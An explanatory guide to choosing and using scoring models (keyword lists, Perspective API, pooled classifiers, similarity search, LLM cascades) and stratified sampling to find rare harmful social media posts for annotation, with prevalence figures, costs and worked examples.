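# Using a scoring model to find rare harmful posts for annotation in very large unlabelled corpora

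## Why random sampling finds too few harmful posts

Large online platforms use classifiers to find content that breaks their rules. A classifier here is a program that labels a post, for instance as hate speech or not. Building one requires an annotated dataset, which is a set of posts that people have read and marked against a written definition. A post that meets the definition is a positive, and every other post is a negative. The posts come from a corpus, the full collection of unlabelled posts, which often contains tens of millions. Annotators can't read them all, so somebody has to choose which ones they see.

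Choosing posts to label at random works badly here because almost every post is harmless, though it is the right method for most surveys. As a running example, suppose a corpus has 50 million posts, of which 100,000 are harmful (positives), and the budget covers 20,000 labels. The prevalence, meaning the share of posts that are positive, is 0.2%. A random sample of 20,000 posts will contain about 40 positives, and the annotators will spend nearly all their time on the other 19,960.

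Using labels from an existing dataset doesn't usually solve this problem. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a filter for harmful text, and reports that models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's own traffic. The public texts were usually shorter and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. So at least some of the labels have to come from the corpus the classifier will be used on.

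### What the labels are for

Random sampling hurts training most. A classifier learns from the contrast between positives and negatives, and 40 positives cover very little of the range of harmful content. A model that labelled every post negative would label 99.8% of the random sample correctly, so the sample provides little training signal for doing better. A training set doesn't have to resemble the corpus. It can be a third or a half positives, as long as the positives vary and the negatives include posts that are easy to mistake for them.

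Testing is pickier. Suppose that 100,000 posts contain 200 positives, and that a classifier flags 300 posts, of which 150 are positives. Its recall, the share of all positives that it finds, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are positive, is 150 out of 300, or 50%. Its false positive rate, the share of negatives that it wrongly marks as positive, is 150 out of 99,800, or 0.15%. (Annotators have a false positive rate too, with the same definition.)

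On a test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same classifier with the same rates would flag 750 positives and one or two negatives, giving a precision above 99%. The precision differs only because the mix of posts has changed. A precision figure therefore applies to the platform only if the test sample has the corpus's proportions, or if the tester can adjust the figure to match them. Measuring recall precisely requires many positives. If a random test sample holds 40 of them and the classifier finds 30, the measured recall is 75%, but the true value could plausibly lie between about 60% and 86%.

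A plain random sample is nearly good enough for estimating prevalence. With 20,000 labels in the running example, the estimate will usually fall between 0.14% and 0.26%. That range is wide, but the estimate is unbiased. For training a classifier, however, the sample provides only about 40 harmful posts, and labelling it uses the whole budget.

### How rare harmful posts are

*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, cites earlier work that put hate speech at 0.003% to 0.7% of posts, depending on the platform and the period, with about 0.5% for Twitter in the United States. In the study's own random sample of 30,000 tweets, from a collection spanning 2007 to 2023, 0.16% were hateful, or about 48 tweets. Another 1.6% were offensive, meaning that they insulted a person without attacking a group. Offensive tweets were about ten times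 as common as hateful ones, so the measured prevalence of harmful posts depends heavily on whether the definition includes them.

Narrower categories are even rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts (texts that users type into a language model) that OpenAI had sampled by 2022, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%.

Meta instead measures the share of views that contain hate speech. It samples occasions on which somebody saw a piece of content, and reviewers label what was on the screen (Kantor, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). Its first published figure, for July to September 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook. A year later, Rosen (2021) reported about 0.05% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. The figure for the third quarter of 2023 was 0.02%, steady since early 2022, according to Statista's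 *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide*.

The latest number is about the same. *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (Michael West Media, 2026) reports that Meta's global director of core policy told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that roughly 0.02% of content was hateful conduct, Meta's current term for hate speech. The director presumably meant views, since Meta measures those. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that a witness at the same hearings quoted a figure of 0.01% of views from Meta's reporting, but for antisemitic content, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

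Meta still reports the prevalence of hateful conduct, now twice a year, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The summary of the January to June 2026 edition gives no number for it. Meta wrote there that prevalence had "remained consistent across most problem areas" and named two exceptions, nudity and graphic violence.

Critics doubt that a steady prevalence of 0.02% means much. In January 2025 Meta stopped proactively removing most hate speech and began to wait for user reports. According to Information Age, Facebook's removals fell from about 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Yet a Meta spokesman quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) said that prevalence "did not increase throughout 2025". *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the campaign group Online Hate Prevention Institute, argues that removals could not have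 fallen like this without prevalence rising, unless users would never have seen the removed posts or the metric fails to capture what they do see.

That seems too strong. Meta changed its definitions and thresholds in the same month, so SMEX, a digital rights group, warns against comparing the figures before and after. Leaving up more posts might also add too few views to change Meta's rounded figure. The Online Hate Prevention Institute puts hateful views at 577,430 a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users, or nearly six per user. At that rate, 3 billion users would account for about 17 billion views a year, or a little over 4 billion a quarter (the institute's own worldwide total, 5.8 billion a year, doesn't follow from its rate). If Facebook leaves up another 4.6 million posts and each draws 100 views, hateful views rise by about a tenth, which wouldn't show after Meta rounds to 0.02%.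 If each draws 1,000 views, the total doubles. The dispute depends on how many people would have seen those posts, which removal counts don't measure.

Published prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Instagram's figure for nudity went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and workflows.

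Harmful posts' share of views can differ from their share of all posts, so confusing the two can mislead anyone planning an annotation project. Kantor's reason for counting views is that one post can go viral while another sits online for years with a handful of readers. Suppose that 20 posts in 10,000 are hateful, that each of them gets 10 views before moderators remove it, and that every other post gets 100. Hateful posts are then 0.2% of posts and 0.02% of views. A company that samples its posts for annotation would find ten times as many positives as the views figure suggests. If hateful posts spread faster than the rest, it would find fewer than that figure suggests.

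Removals are a poor estimate of either share because they leave out the harmful posts a platform misses. Information Age reported that TikTok told the royal commission it had removed more than 270,000 of 336 million videos in 2025, or about 0.08%, for breaching its safety and civility rules. The running example uses a share of posts, 0.2%, which is close to the Nigerian measurement.

### What 20,000 random labels yield

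The expected number of positives in a random sample is the number of labels times the prevalence, so the number of labels needed is the number of positives wanted divided by the prevalence. In the running example, finding 2,000 positives would take 2,000 / 0.002 = 1,000,000 labels, which is fifty times the budget.

| Content and unit | Prevalence | Positives in 20,000 random draws | Random draws for 2,000 positives |
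| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, US Twitter (posts) | 0.5% | 100 | 400,000 |
| Running example (posts) | 0.2% | 40 | 1 million |
| Hate speech, Nigerian Twitter (posts) | 0.16% | 32 | 1.25 million |
| Self-harm, OpenAI (prompts) | 0.04% | 8 | 5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook, 2023 (views) | 0.02% | 4 | 10 million |
| Threatening hate, OpenAI (prompts) | 0.017% | 3 | 11.8 million |

These are averages. A sample expected to contain 40 positives will usually contain between 28 and 52, and one expected to contain 3.4 has about a one-in-thirty chance of containing none.

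At an assumed 30 seconds per post, labelling a million posts takes more than 8,300 hours. Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators label every tweet, which would raise the total to 25,000 hours. The same study sorts hateful tweets into six groups by target, including women, Muslims and people from the north of Nigeria. If 40 positives were split evenly among six groups, each would have fewer than seven. Real positives don't split evenly, so some groups would have even fewer.

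### From keyword lists to model scores

The older remedy was to compile a list of slurs and insults, search for posts containing them, and send the matches to annotators. Tonneau and colleagues used this method for part of their training data, with 89 hate-related keywords and 45 words for communities often targeted by hate. A third of the 1,607 tweets they labelled this way were hateful, compared with about one in 625 in their random sample.

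The drawback of using a keyword list is that it skews the sample towards hate speech containing the listed words. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords, compared with only 7.5% in the keyword sample. (The 94% figure is based on some 48 tweets, so it could be off by several points.) A classifier trained on the keyword sample therefore gets many examples of hate speech containing a few dozen words and very few of hate speech without them.

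In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues moved away from pure keyword search. They started with 32 million tweets and used a method they called boosted random sampling. They drew a large part of their sample at random, then added tweets that were more likely to be abusive because they contained at least one word from a dictionary of offensive terms and a sentiment analysis program rated them strongly negative. Crowd workers then classified the tweets. Of the roughly 80,000 tweets in the paper's dataset, 59% were normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful. In a later release of just under 100,000 tweets, 54% were normal, 14% spam, 27% abusive and 5% hateful.

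Either way, the hateful share is at least ten times the 0.5% measured on US Twitter, although the definitions differ, so the comparison is rough. The boost still relied on a dictionary, but the random part included tweets that no dictionary would have caught. The combination of two signs was already a crude score.

Later projects replaced the hand-made rule with a trained model. OpenAI used its most recent moderation model to pick likely violations out of random traffic, and Tonneau and colleagues used a model to choose a second batch of training tweets. About a quarter of that batch was hateful, not far below the proportion in the keyword sample, and 72.5% of its hateful tweets contained none of the keywords.

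| Term | Meaning | A small count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring model | The model that gives every post in the corpus a number for how likely it is to be harmful. It selects posts and never supplies their labels. | 50 million posts get 50 million scores |
| Quantile | A cut-off by rank, whatever the scores themselves are | The top 1% of 50 million posts is 500,000 posts |
| Stratum | One of the groups into which the researcher divides the corpus before sampling, usually by score | The top 1% and the other 99% make two strata |
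| Enriched sample | A sample for annotation in which positives are deliberately more common than in the corpus | 300 positives in 1,000 posts, where a random 1,000 would hold 2 |
| Inclusion probability | The chance that a given post had of selection for annotation | Drawing 100 posts from a stratum of 1,000 gives each a chance of 1 in 10 |
| Sampling weight | One divided by the inclusion probability: the number of corpus posts that one labelled post stands for | Each of those 100 posts stands for 10 |
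| Active learning | Labelling in rounds, with a model trained on the labels so far choosing the next posts | 25 rounds of 100 labels give 2,500 |

In a random sample of 20,000 from the running example, every post has an inclusion probability of 1 in 2,500 and a sampling weight of 2,500, the inverse of that probability. The 40 positives therefore represent 40 × 2,500 = 100,000 posts, which is the correct total. An enriched sample deliberately gives high-scoring posts a larger chance of selection, and so a smaller weight, than low-scoring posts. The calculation still works as long as every post had some chance of selection and the researcher recorded it. Under a pure keyword search, posts without a keyword have an inclusion probability of zero, so their weight is undefined and no later correction can account for them.

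## Choosing the model that scores the corpus

If the scoring model gives a harmless post a high score, the annotators mark the post as negative and the project wastes at most one label. If it gives a harmful post a low score, the error is worse, because the annotators will probably never see the post. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) make the related point in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* that a model that picks candidates needs less precision than one that labels them.

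### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequencies, so that 90% of the posts scored 0.9 are positive. Selection doesn't require calibration, because a researcher who takes the top 1% of posts uses only their order. Halving every score would leave the same 500,000 posts at the top.

A score can be useful for choosing posts to label even when it is far from the share of posts with that score that are positive. Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, is an example. Its maker, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, normalised the scores to a dataset that was half toxic, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). If a score of 0.9 is exactly right for such a dataset, a post with that score has 9 to 1 odds of being positive there. The running example has 499 negatives for every positive, so the odds drop to 9 to 499,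 a probability of about 1.8%. That is still about nine times the corpus average, so the post is a good candidate for labelling.

If a model ranks coded threats below ordinary football talk, rescaling its scores can't fix the order. Scores also need to be comparable across the corpus. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In a corpus with both languages, a single ranking would push Hindi abuse far down the list. Ranking each language separately avoids most of this problem.

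### Keyword lists and Perspective API

A keyword search over 50 million posts takes almost no compute, but it only sorts them into matches and non-matches, without ranking the posts in either group. The matches can also come from very few people. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) discusses a dataset that Waseem and Hovy built from 17 keywords. Hateful tweets made up 31% of it, but a single user had written 96% of the racist ones.

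For years Perspective was the obvious ready-made alternative. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned scores between 0 and 1 for general toxicity and for narrower attributes such as attacks on identity. It's no longer an option for a new project. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access or larger quotas in February. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

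Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Among other things, they criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without publishing a changelog or letting users stay on an old version. They cite an experiment in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention.

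An update to the scoring model between projects does little harm, but one partway through a project could ruin the selection, because scores from before and after the update would no longer be on the same scale. Perspective takes a tenth of a second to respond, so a researcher sending it 50 million posts one at a time would need 58 days.

The available replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, covers seven languages and was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so it can also change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both proper versioning and a clear statement of what it measures. That standard is probably too strict for selecting posts to annotate, because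 a downloaded model file doesn't change and the annotators apply the project's own definition whatever the model was built to detect.

### Small classifiers on real posts

The next option is a small classifier already trained on older hate speech datasets. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of such models on ordinary posts. It used 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, all posted on 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and the study then scored the tweets with Perspective, popular open classifiers and two small language models.

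The study measured average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A random ordering would score roughly the prevalence, about 0.7% here. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on older academic datasets. The study concludes that public models make too many errors to remove posts automatically.

The results are more encouraging for choosing posts to label. In most of the languages and countries, the top 1% of tweets by score contained 20–40% of all hateful tweets, so hate was 20 to 40 times as common there as in the corpus. The top 10% contained 70–90%, except in Turkish, where it contained 40%. These figures probably overstate the models' performance a little, since they come from whichever model did best on the same tweets, and some samples contained very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya).

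The running example uses values from the middle of those ranges. The top 1%, or 500,000 posts, contains 30,000 of the 100,000 positives, and the top 10% contains 80,000. Annotators reading random posts from the top 1% would find 6 positives per 100 posts, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of the whole corpus.

Political hate was over-represented among the missed hateful tweets (those outside the top 1%) in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in 7. Older datasets contain little political hate, which is a likely reason it was missed. Detection was better where the targets in the older datasets matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but it was not significantly related to the amount of training data. So it makes sense to consider which kinds of harm a classifier's training data covers before considering the size of that data.

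Offensive tweets that weren't hateful made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. They lower the yield but are still useful negatives for training.

The best model's average precision was 23.1% across the five European languages (English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish), but only 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

 

Perspective beat the open classifiers in most settings. Nigeria was an exception, with a locally trained classifier reaching 30.9% against Perspective's 8.6%. This is consistent with the earlier Nigerian study, in which Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors built on US data transfer poorly to Nigerian tweets.

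### Pooling several classifiers

Any single classifier will miss some kinds of harmful posts, so Rahman and colleagues combined 25 classifiers. They borrowed the method, called pooling, from research on search engines, where people judge documents selected by several systems. Pooling has four steps.

1. Train every classifier on every earlier dataset. They used five classifiers, from simple logistic regression to the language model BERT, and five hate speech datasets, which gave 25 trained models.
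2. Score a random collection. They gathered tweets from Twitter's random feed in May and June 2017, removed retweets, duplicates, tweets with links and tweets not in English, and scored the remaining 13.6 million with every model.
3. Put a tweet in the pool if at least one model scores it above a threshold.
4. Draw tweets from the pool at random until the annotation budget runs out.

The team drew tweets at random in the last step because they had found less varied hate when they annotated only the top-ranked tweets. A lower threshold adds variety but also lets in more harmless tweets.

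Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,999 tweets in the main round. After the team discarded 274 with inconsistent answers, 4,725 remained, of which about 670 (14%) were hateful. At the 0.5% prevalence measured on US Twitter, a random sample of that size would contain about 24 hateful tweets.

Rahman and colleagues used the word list of Founta and colleagues to measure how much of the hate in the pool contained no known hate words. They report "relative coverage", which is the number of hateful tweets without a listed word divided by the number with one. A dataset built purely from the list would score zero. The pool scored 14.6%, compared with 10.4% for the Founta dataset. As shares of all hateful tweets, these figures are 12.7% (14.6 / 114.6) and 9.4%.

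That's a small improvement. Two thirds of the tweets in the team's test set contained a listed word, so the 25 models seem to have relied heavily on those words too. In the Nigerian random sample, 94% of hateful tweets contained no keyword. The word lists differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but pooling may still miss a lot of hate expressed in ordinary words.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Tweets that score below the threshold cannot enter the dataset, however hateful they are. The models can carry topics from the earlier datasets, such as sexism in sport or the 2020 US election, into the new one. A shallow pool leaves many hateful tweets unannotated, and using too few models or models that are too similar makes this worse. The method also needs earlier datasets, which many languages lack.

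The shared threshold also lets one model fill the pool by itself if it gives high scores to everything. Taking the top 1% from each model gives every model the same number of nominations, and their scores do not need to share a scale.

### Similarity to known examples

Researchers who already have a few hundred harmful posts can search for similar ones. A model turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The researchers then rank posts by their distance from the known examples. This needs no classifier training, and covering a new slang term or meme takes only a few new examples.

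*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a video moderation system at TikTok that uses this method as its first stage. This stage compares each upload with a bank of "seed" videos supplied by clustering and human annotators. It filters out 97.5% of traffic before a large model examines the rest. The whole system uses 1.5% of the computing needed to run the large model on everything.

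It is unclear how many harmful videos the first stage discards. Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test videos from those that had passed it, so their accuracy figures don't measure what it missed. They acknowledge the risk that it discards harmful videos.

Qiao and colleagues describe how Google's advertising team cut 400 million images to 400,000 in a similar way. The team looked for images resembling known violations and for other images from the same accounts, and it removed duplicates. Removing duplicates is worthwhile for text too, since labelling the same text twice adds little. Researchers who do this need to record how many copies each remaining post represents to avoid undercounting later. Searching by account is riskier, because it can fill a dataset with posts by a few prolific users.

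### Large language models and the cost of a cascade

A large language model can apply a written definition without any training examples. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 3,306 English posts from the social network Bluesky. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and each fitted on a single consumer graphics card. The open-weight models had recall of 81–97% and false positive rates of 0–9%, about as good as the four commercial models (72–98% and 1–7%).

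Even at those rates, most flagged posts would be negative, because harmful posts are so rare. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, a model run over the whole running example would flag 90,000 positives and 998,000 negatives, so about 8% of the flagged posts would be positive. With a false positive rate of 9%, only 2% would be positive. Recall may also be lower in practice, since Bluesky's moderators had already found many of the harmful posts in the test.

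A yes-or-no answer does not rank those million flagged posts. Wang and colleagues rank them using the model's internal scores for the two possible answers. If these are *a* for "yes" and *b* for "no", the post's score is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), which lies between 0 and 1. Not every hosted model exposes these numbers, so a researcher should check before choosing one.

Hosted models can also refuse to process the posts that matter most. In the test on threats, Microsoft's content filter blocked between 255 and 324 posts, depending on the model. Chou and colleagues counted each refusal as a "yes", which is sensible for selection because treating refusals as missing data would drop some of the worst posts.

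To save money, a project can use a cascade, in which a cheap model filters the corpus and the large model scores only the posts that pass. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes a language model as a filter in front of human reviewers and stresses that any such filter needs a minimum recall. The cheap model in a cascade needs one too. In the running example, if it passes the top 10%, 20,000 of the positives never reach the large model.

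In the running example, suppose that a small classifier scores 1,000 posts a second on a graphics card rented at $2 an hour. It finishes 50 million posts in about 14 hours, for $28. Suppose that the large model then reads the top 5 million, with 400 tokens (word fragments) of input per request for the definition and the post. Costbench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) listed OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on 10 October 2026, with half off for batch jobs. LM Market Cap's *OpenAI API pricing* lists gpt-oss-20b, one of the open-weight models in the Bluesky test, at $0.03 for input and $0.14 for output.

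| Large model and length of answer | Top 10% (5 million posts) | Whole corpus (50 million posts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna, batch, 5 output tokens | $106 | $1,063 |
| GPT-6 Luna, batch, 300 output tokens | $475 | $4,750 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 300 output tokens | $270 | $2,700 |

The longer answers allow for models that reason before they reply. Including the $28 first stage, the cascade costs roughly $130 to $500. Human labels cost far more. Rahman and colleagues paid three crowd workers a total of about 51 cents per tweet, so labelling 20,000 posts at that rate would cost about $10,200.

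At these prices, a text project can afford to let the first stage pass on a large share of posts. Passing the top 30% to GPT-6 Luna with short answers would cost about $320, and running it on the whole corpus would cost less than buying 2,100 human labels. A cascade still makes sense for video, much larger corpora, or long prompts with many examples.

### Safety classifiers outside English

Since 2023 several companies have released open "guard" models, which are language models that detect harmful text. Many cover several languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish safety classifiers. The smaller versions could plausibly score a whole corpus.

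Guard models may score posts poorly for two reasons. First, developers built many of them to check conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 3, for instance, classifies prompts and responses in eight languages (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). A request for help with a crime looks quite different from a hateful reply to a stranger. Second, a model that officially supports a language may not work well everywhere people speak it, a problem that *TWGuard* (2026) examines for Taiwan.

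There is little evidence on how well the newest models rank ordinary social media posts in languages other than English. In *HateDay*, two language models with 8 billion parameters generally did worse than Perspective, but those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The Bluesky test used newer models but only English posts.

| Option | What it finds | What it tends to miss | Cost for 50 million posts |
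| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | Posts with listed words | Harm in ordinary words, new slang | Close to zero |
| Perspective API | Open insults and abuse | Implicit hate, text after 501 characters | Free, but ends on 31 December 2026 |
| One small classifier | Harm like its training data | Targets that older datasets neglect | About $30 |
| 25 pooled classifiers | A wider range of such harm | Topics absent from all the older datasets | Up to about $700 |
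| Similarity search | Variants of known examples | Harm unlike any known example | About $30 |
| Cascade with a large language model | Harm that fits a written definition | Whatever the first stage ranks too low | About $130 to $500 |

The costs for small classifiers, pooling and similarity search all assume the same $28 per model for one pass over the corpus.

### Testing the candidates on a pilot

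Published results rarely match a project's language, platform and definition, so the safest way to choose a model is to run a pilot. The researcher draws perhaps 500,000 random posts from the corpus, scores them with each candidate model, and has annotators label 100 posts at each of several ranks without seeing the scores. The table gives the figures for the running example, with the cautious assumption that only the small classifier is used.

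| Rank by score | Posts in corpus | Positives in corpus | Average positives per 100 labels | Usual range in 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.1% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 12 to 28 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 450,000 | 20,000 | 4.4 | 1 to 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 4.5 million | 50,000 | 1.1 | 0 to 4 |
| Bottom 90% | 45 million | 20,000 | 0.04 | 0 or 1 |

Labelling a hundred posts per rank is enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to tell two similar models apart. If 20 of the hundred posts labelled from one model's top 0.1% are positive and 8 of another's are, the first model is very likely better at that rank. If the second model has 15, the difference could easily be chance.

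A high yield among the top-ranked posts isn't enough to justify choosing a model. A model that detects only one notorious slur might find 60 harmful posts per 100 labelled at the top of the ranking and almost none further down. The yield in the middle ranks shows whether the model also finds other kinds of harmful post.

The bottom 90% is nearly impossible to check by random sampling, because finding no positives in 100 posts is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.6%, or 1.6 million missed positives. A better check is to collect about 50 known harmful posts of each kind, such as threats, political hate and abuse of women, and look up where each would rank among the 500,000. If 40 of the 50 threats reach the top 1% but only 10 of the political posts do, the model will supply far too few examples of political hate. Adding a second model that ranks the political posts higher, or a similarity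 search based on them, would help.

The known positives should come from user reports or moderators' records where possible. Examples found with keywords will inflate the scores of models that behave like keyword filters, and invented sentences are often too easy. The models in *HateDay* reached an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate speech detectors, compared with 9.4% on random tweets. The same check should cover posts that use dialects or mention minority groups, which many classifiers score too high.

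Testing three candidates at the top three ranks takes at most 900 labels, or 4.5% of the budget. The project can use those labels later if it records each post's inclusion probability.

### Freezing the model and storing the scores

After the pilot, the researcher should freeze the chosen model and score the entire corpus with that version. They should record the model file or dated version, the prompt, any limit on text length, the date, and the score of every post, labelled or not. Fifty million scores at four bytes each take 200 megabytes, so there is little reason to discard them.

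The sampling weights depend on those scores. Suppose a project takes half its labelled posts from the top 1% of scores and half from the rest, giving each post in the top 1% a 1 in 50 chance of selection and every other post a 1 in 4,950 chance. If somebody later rescores the corpus with an updated model and a labelled positive drops out of the top 1%, the calculation will count it as 4,950 harmful posts instead of 50. A retrained model therefore needs a new version number and its own column of scores.

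Running a hosted model again may not reproduce the old scores. Chou and colleagues tried to make their results repeatable by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature, which controls how much answers vary, to zero, but Microsoft's service didn't support the temperature setting and Google's didn't support the seed.

Hartmann and colleagues urge researchers to archive their Perspective scores before the shutdown, along with the query date, the thresholds and, if known, the version. They have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A team that selected posts with Perspective but kept only the labels can still rescore its corpus until 31 December if it has access, but the new scores may differ from those it used to select the posts.

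## Dividing the corpus by score and sharing out the labels

Once every post has a score, the researcher must decide how many labels to allocate to each level of the ranking. Suppose the project in the running example used a cascade, in which a large language model rescored the 30% of posts that a small classifier had ranked highest. The rescoring raises the number of positives in the top 1% from 30,000 to 55,000. The researcher then divides the ranking into four strata and allocates 5,000 labels to each.

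| Stratum by score | Posts | Share positive | Positives in corpus | Expected positives in 5,000 labels | Posts each label stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom 90% | 45 million | 0.04% | 18,000 | 2 | 9,000 |
| Next 9% | 4.5 million | 0.6% | 27,000 | 30 | 900 |
| Next 0.9% | 450,000 | 8% | 36,000 | 400 | 90 |
| Top 0.1% | 50,000 | 38% | 19,000 | 1,900 | 10 |
| Total | 50 million | 0.2% | 100,000 | 2,332 | |

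Positives make up 11.7% of this sample, compared with 0.2% of a random one. All three cut-offs fall among posts that the large model scored, so there is no need to compare its scores with the small classifier's.

### Labelling only the top scores

The simplest design ignores everything below a cut-off. *HSD Shared Task in VLSP Campaign 2019* (2020) describes a Vietnamese dataset built this way. The organisers searched a collection of Facebook posts and comments for the 200 items closest to a list of obscene keywords, and annotators sorted them into hateful, offensive and clean. A classifier trained on those 200 then scored the whole collection, and the organisers took the top-scoring items for each class until they had 25,431. They favoured the two rarer classes, taking up to about 9,000 items for each.

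This method is cheap and finds positives quickly, but the positives probably resemble the 200 obscene items the classifier was trained on. The clean items are the ones it classified with the most confidence, so the sample is likely to lack the harmless posts that are easiest to mistake for hate.

A cut-off also limits the share of positives the project can find, however many labels it buys. In the running example, taking only the top 1% would exclude 45% of all positives, and taking only the top 0.1% would exclude 81%. The pool that Rahman and colleagues built has the same kind of limit, because its score threshold amounts to using two strata and giving one of them no labels.

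A random 20,000 posts from the top 1% would contain about 2,200 positives, slightly fewer than the 2,332 from the four strata, which take a quarter of their labels from the very top. Taking all 20,000 from the top 0.1% would yield 7,600 positives. That sample might suit a team that needs examples for its annotation guidelines, but it is a poor basis for a classifier.

### Bands of equal width

Another design splits the score range into equal bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and draws a set number of posts from each. It covers the whole range and is easy to explain, but scores for rare content bunch near zero.

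This is unavoidable with calibrated scores, because their average equals the prevalence, which is 0.002 in the running example. At most 0.22% of posts can score 0.9 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.002 even if every other post scored zero. By the same reasoning, at least 98% of posts must score below 0.1. The top band could still hold up to 111,000 posts in a corpus of 50 million, but no more than 222 in a collection of 100,000. The lowest band would mix most of the bottom 90% of posts with most of the next 9%, where positives are 15 times as common. Uncalibrated scores may spread out more, depending on the model.

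*A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) covers messages between software developers, fewer than 1% of which were toxic. Its sample includes every text that Perspective scored above 0.5, because few texts scored that high. The researchers divided the lower scores into five bands of width 0.1 and drew 664 code review comments from each. Taking every text in a band is sound because each one then has an inclusion probability of 1 and represents only itself.

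Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023), in *The Uli Dataset*, used equal-width bands to find gendered abuse in tweets in Indian English, Hindi and Tamil. They first collected about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 by searching for slurs and phrases that activists and researchers had suggested, taking tweets from accounts known for abuse, and gathering replies to prominent women. Most of these tweets still weren't abusive, and the budget covered only about 8,000 per language, so the team had to select again, this time by score.

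To score the tweets, they used models trained on existing datasets of offensive language, misogyny and hate speech: five datasets for English, four for Hindi and two for Tamil. They averaged the models' scores for each tweet and sorted the tweets into ten bands by average score. For English and Hindi, they drew 400 tweets from each of the two outermost bands, 1,000 from each of the four middle bands and 800 from each of the four in between. They wanted to balance abuse that existing models identify easily with tweets on which the models disagree, which they expected to have average scores near 0.5.

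Averaging can hide disagreement, though. If one model out of five scores a tweet 1 and the others score it 0, the average is 0.2, the same as for a tweet that all five score 0.2. Taking the top posts from each model separately would keep the first tweet near the front of the annotation queue.

In Tamil, the ten bands held too few tweets to fill such quotas, so Arora and colleagues used two bands instead, split at 0.5, and drew 4,000 tweets from each. This guarantees that half the sample scores above 0.5, but it doesn't control how scores are distributed within each band. If most tweets in the lower band score below 0.1, most of the 4,000 drawn from it will too.

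Reweighting the Uli sample also requires knowing how many tweets were in each band before sampling. Even then, the weighted sample can represent only the 1.3 million collected tweets, not Twitter as a whole, because tweets that met none of the three criteria could not be selected.

### Bands by rank

Quantile bands avoid empty strata because the researcher fixes how many posts each one contains. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, compared quantile bands with equal-width bands in a simulation. They took about 1.7 million news-site comments that already had toxicity labels, hid the labels, and removed comments containing any of ten keywords. Of the remaining comments, 4.1% were toxic. They counted how many labels each design needed to estimate that rate to within 20%.

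Quantile bands did better than equal-width bands, and the best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. In a test on six Reddit forums with eight quantile bands, the estimated saving in labels was 15–42%.

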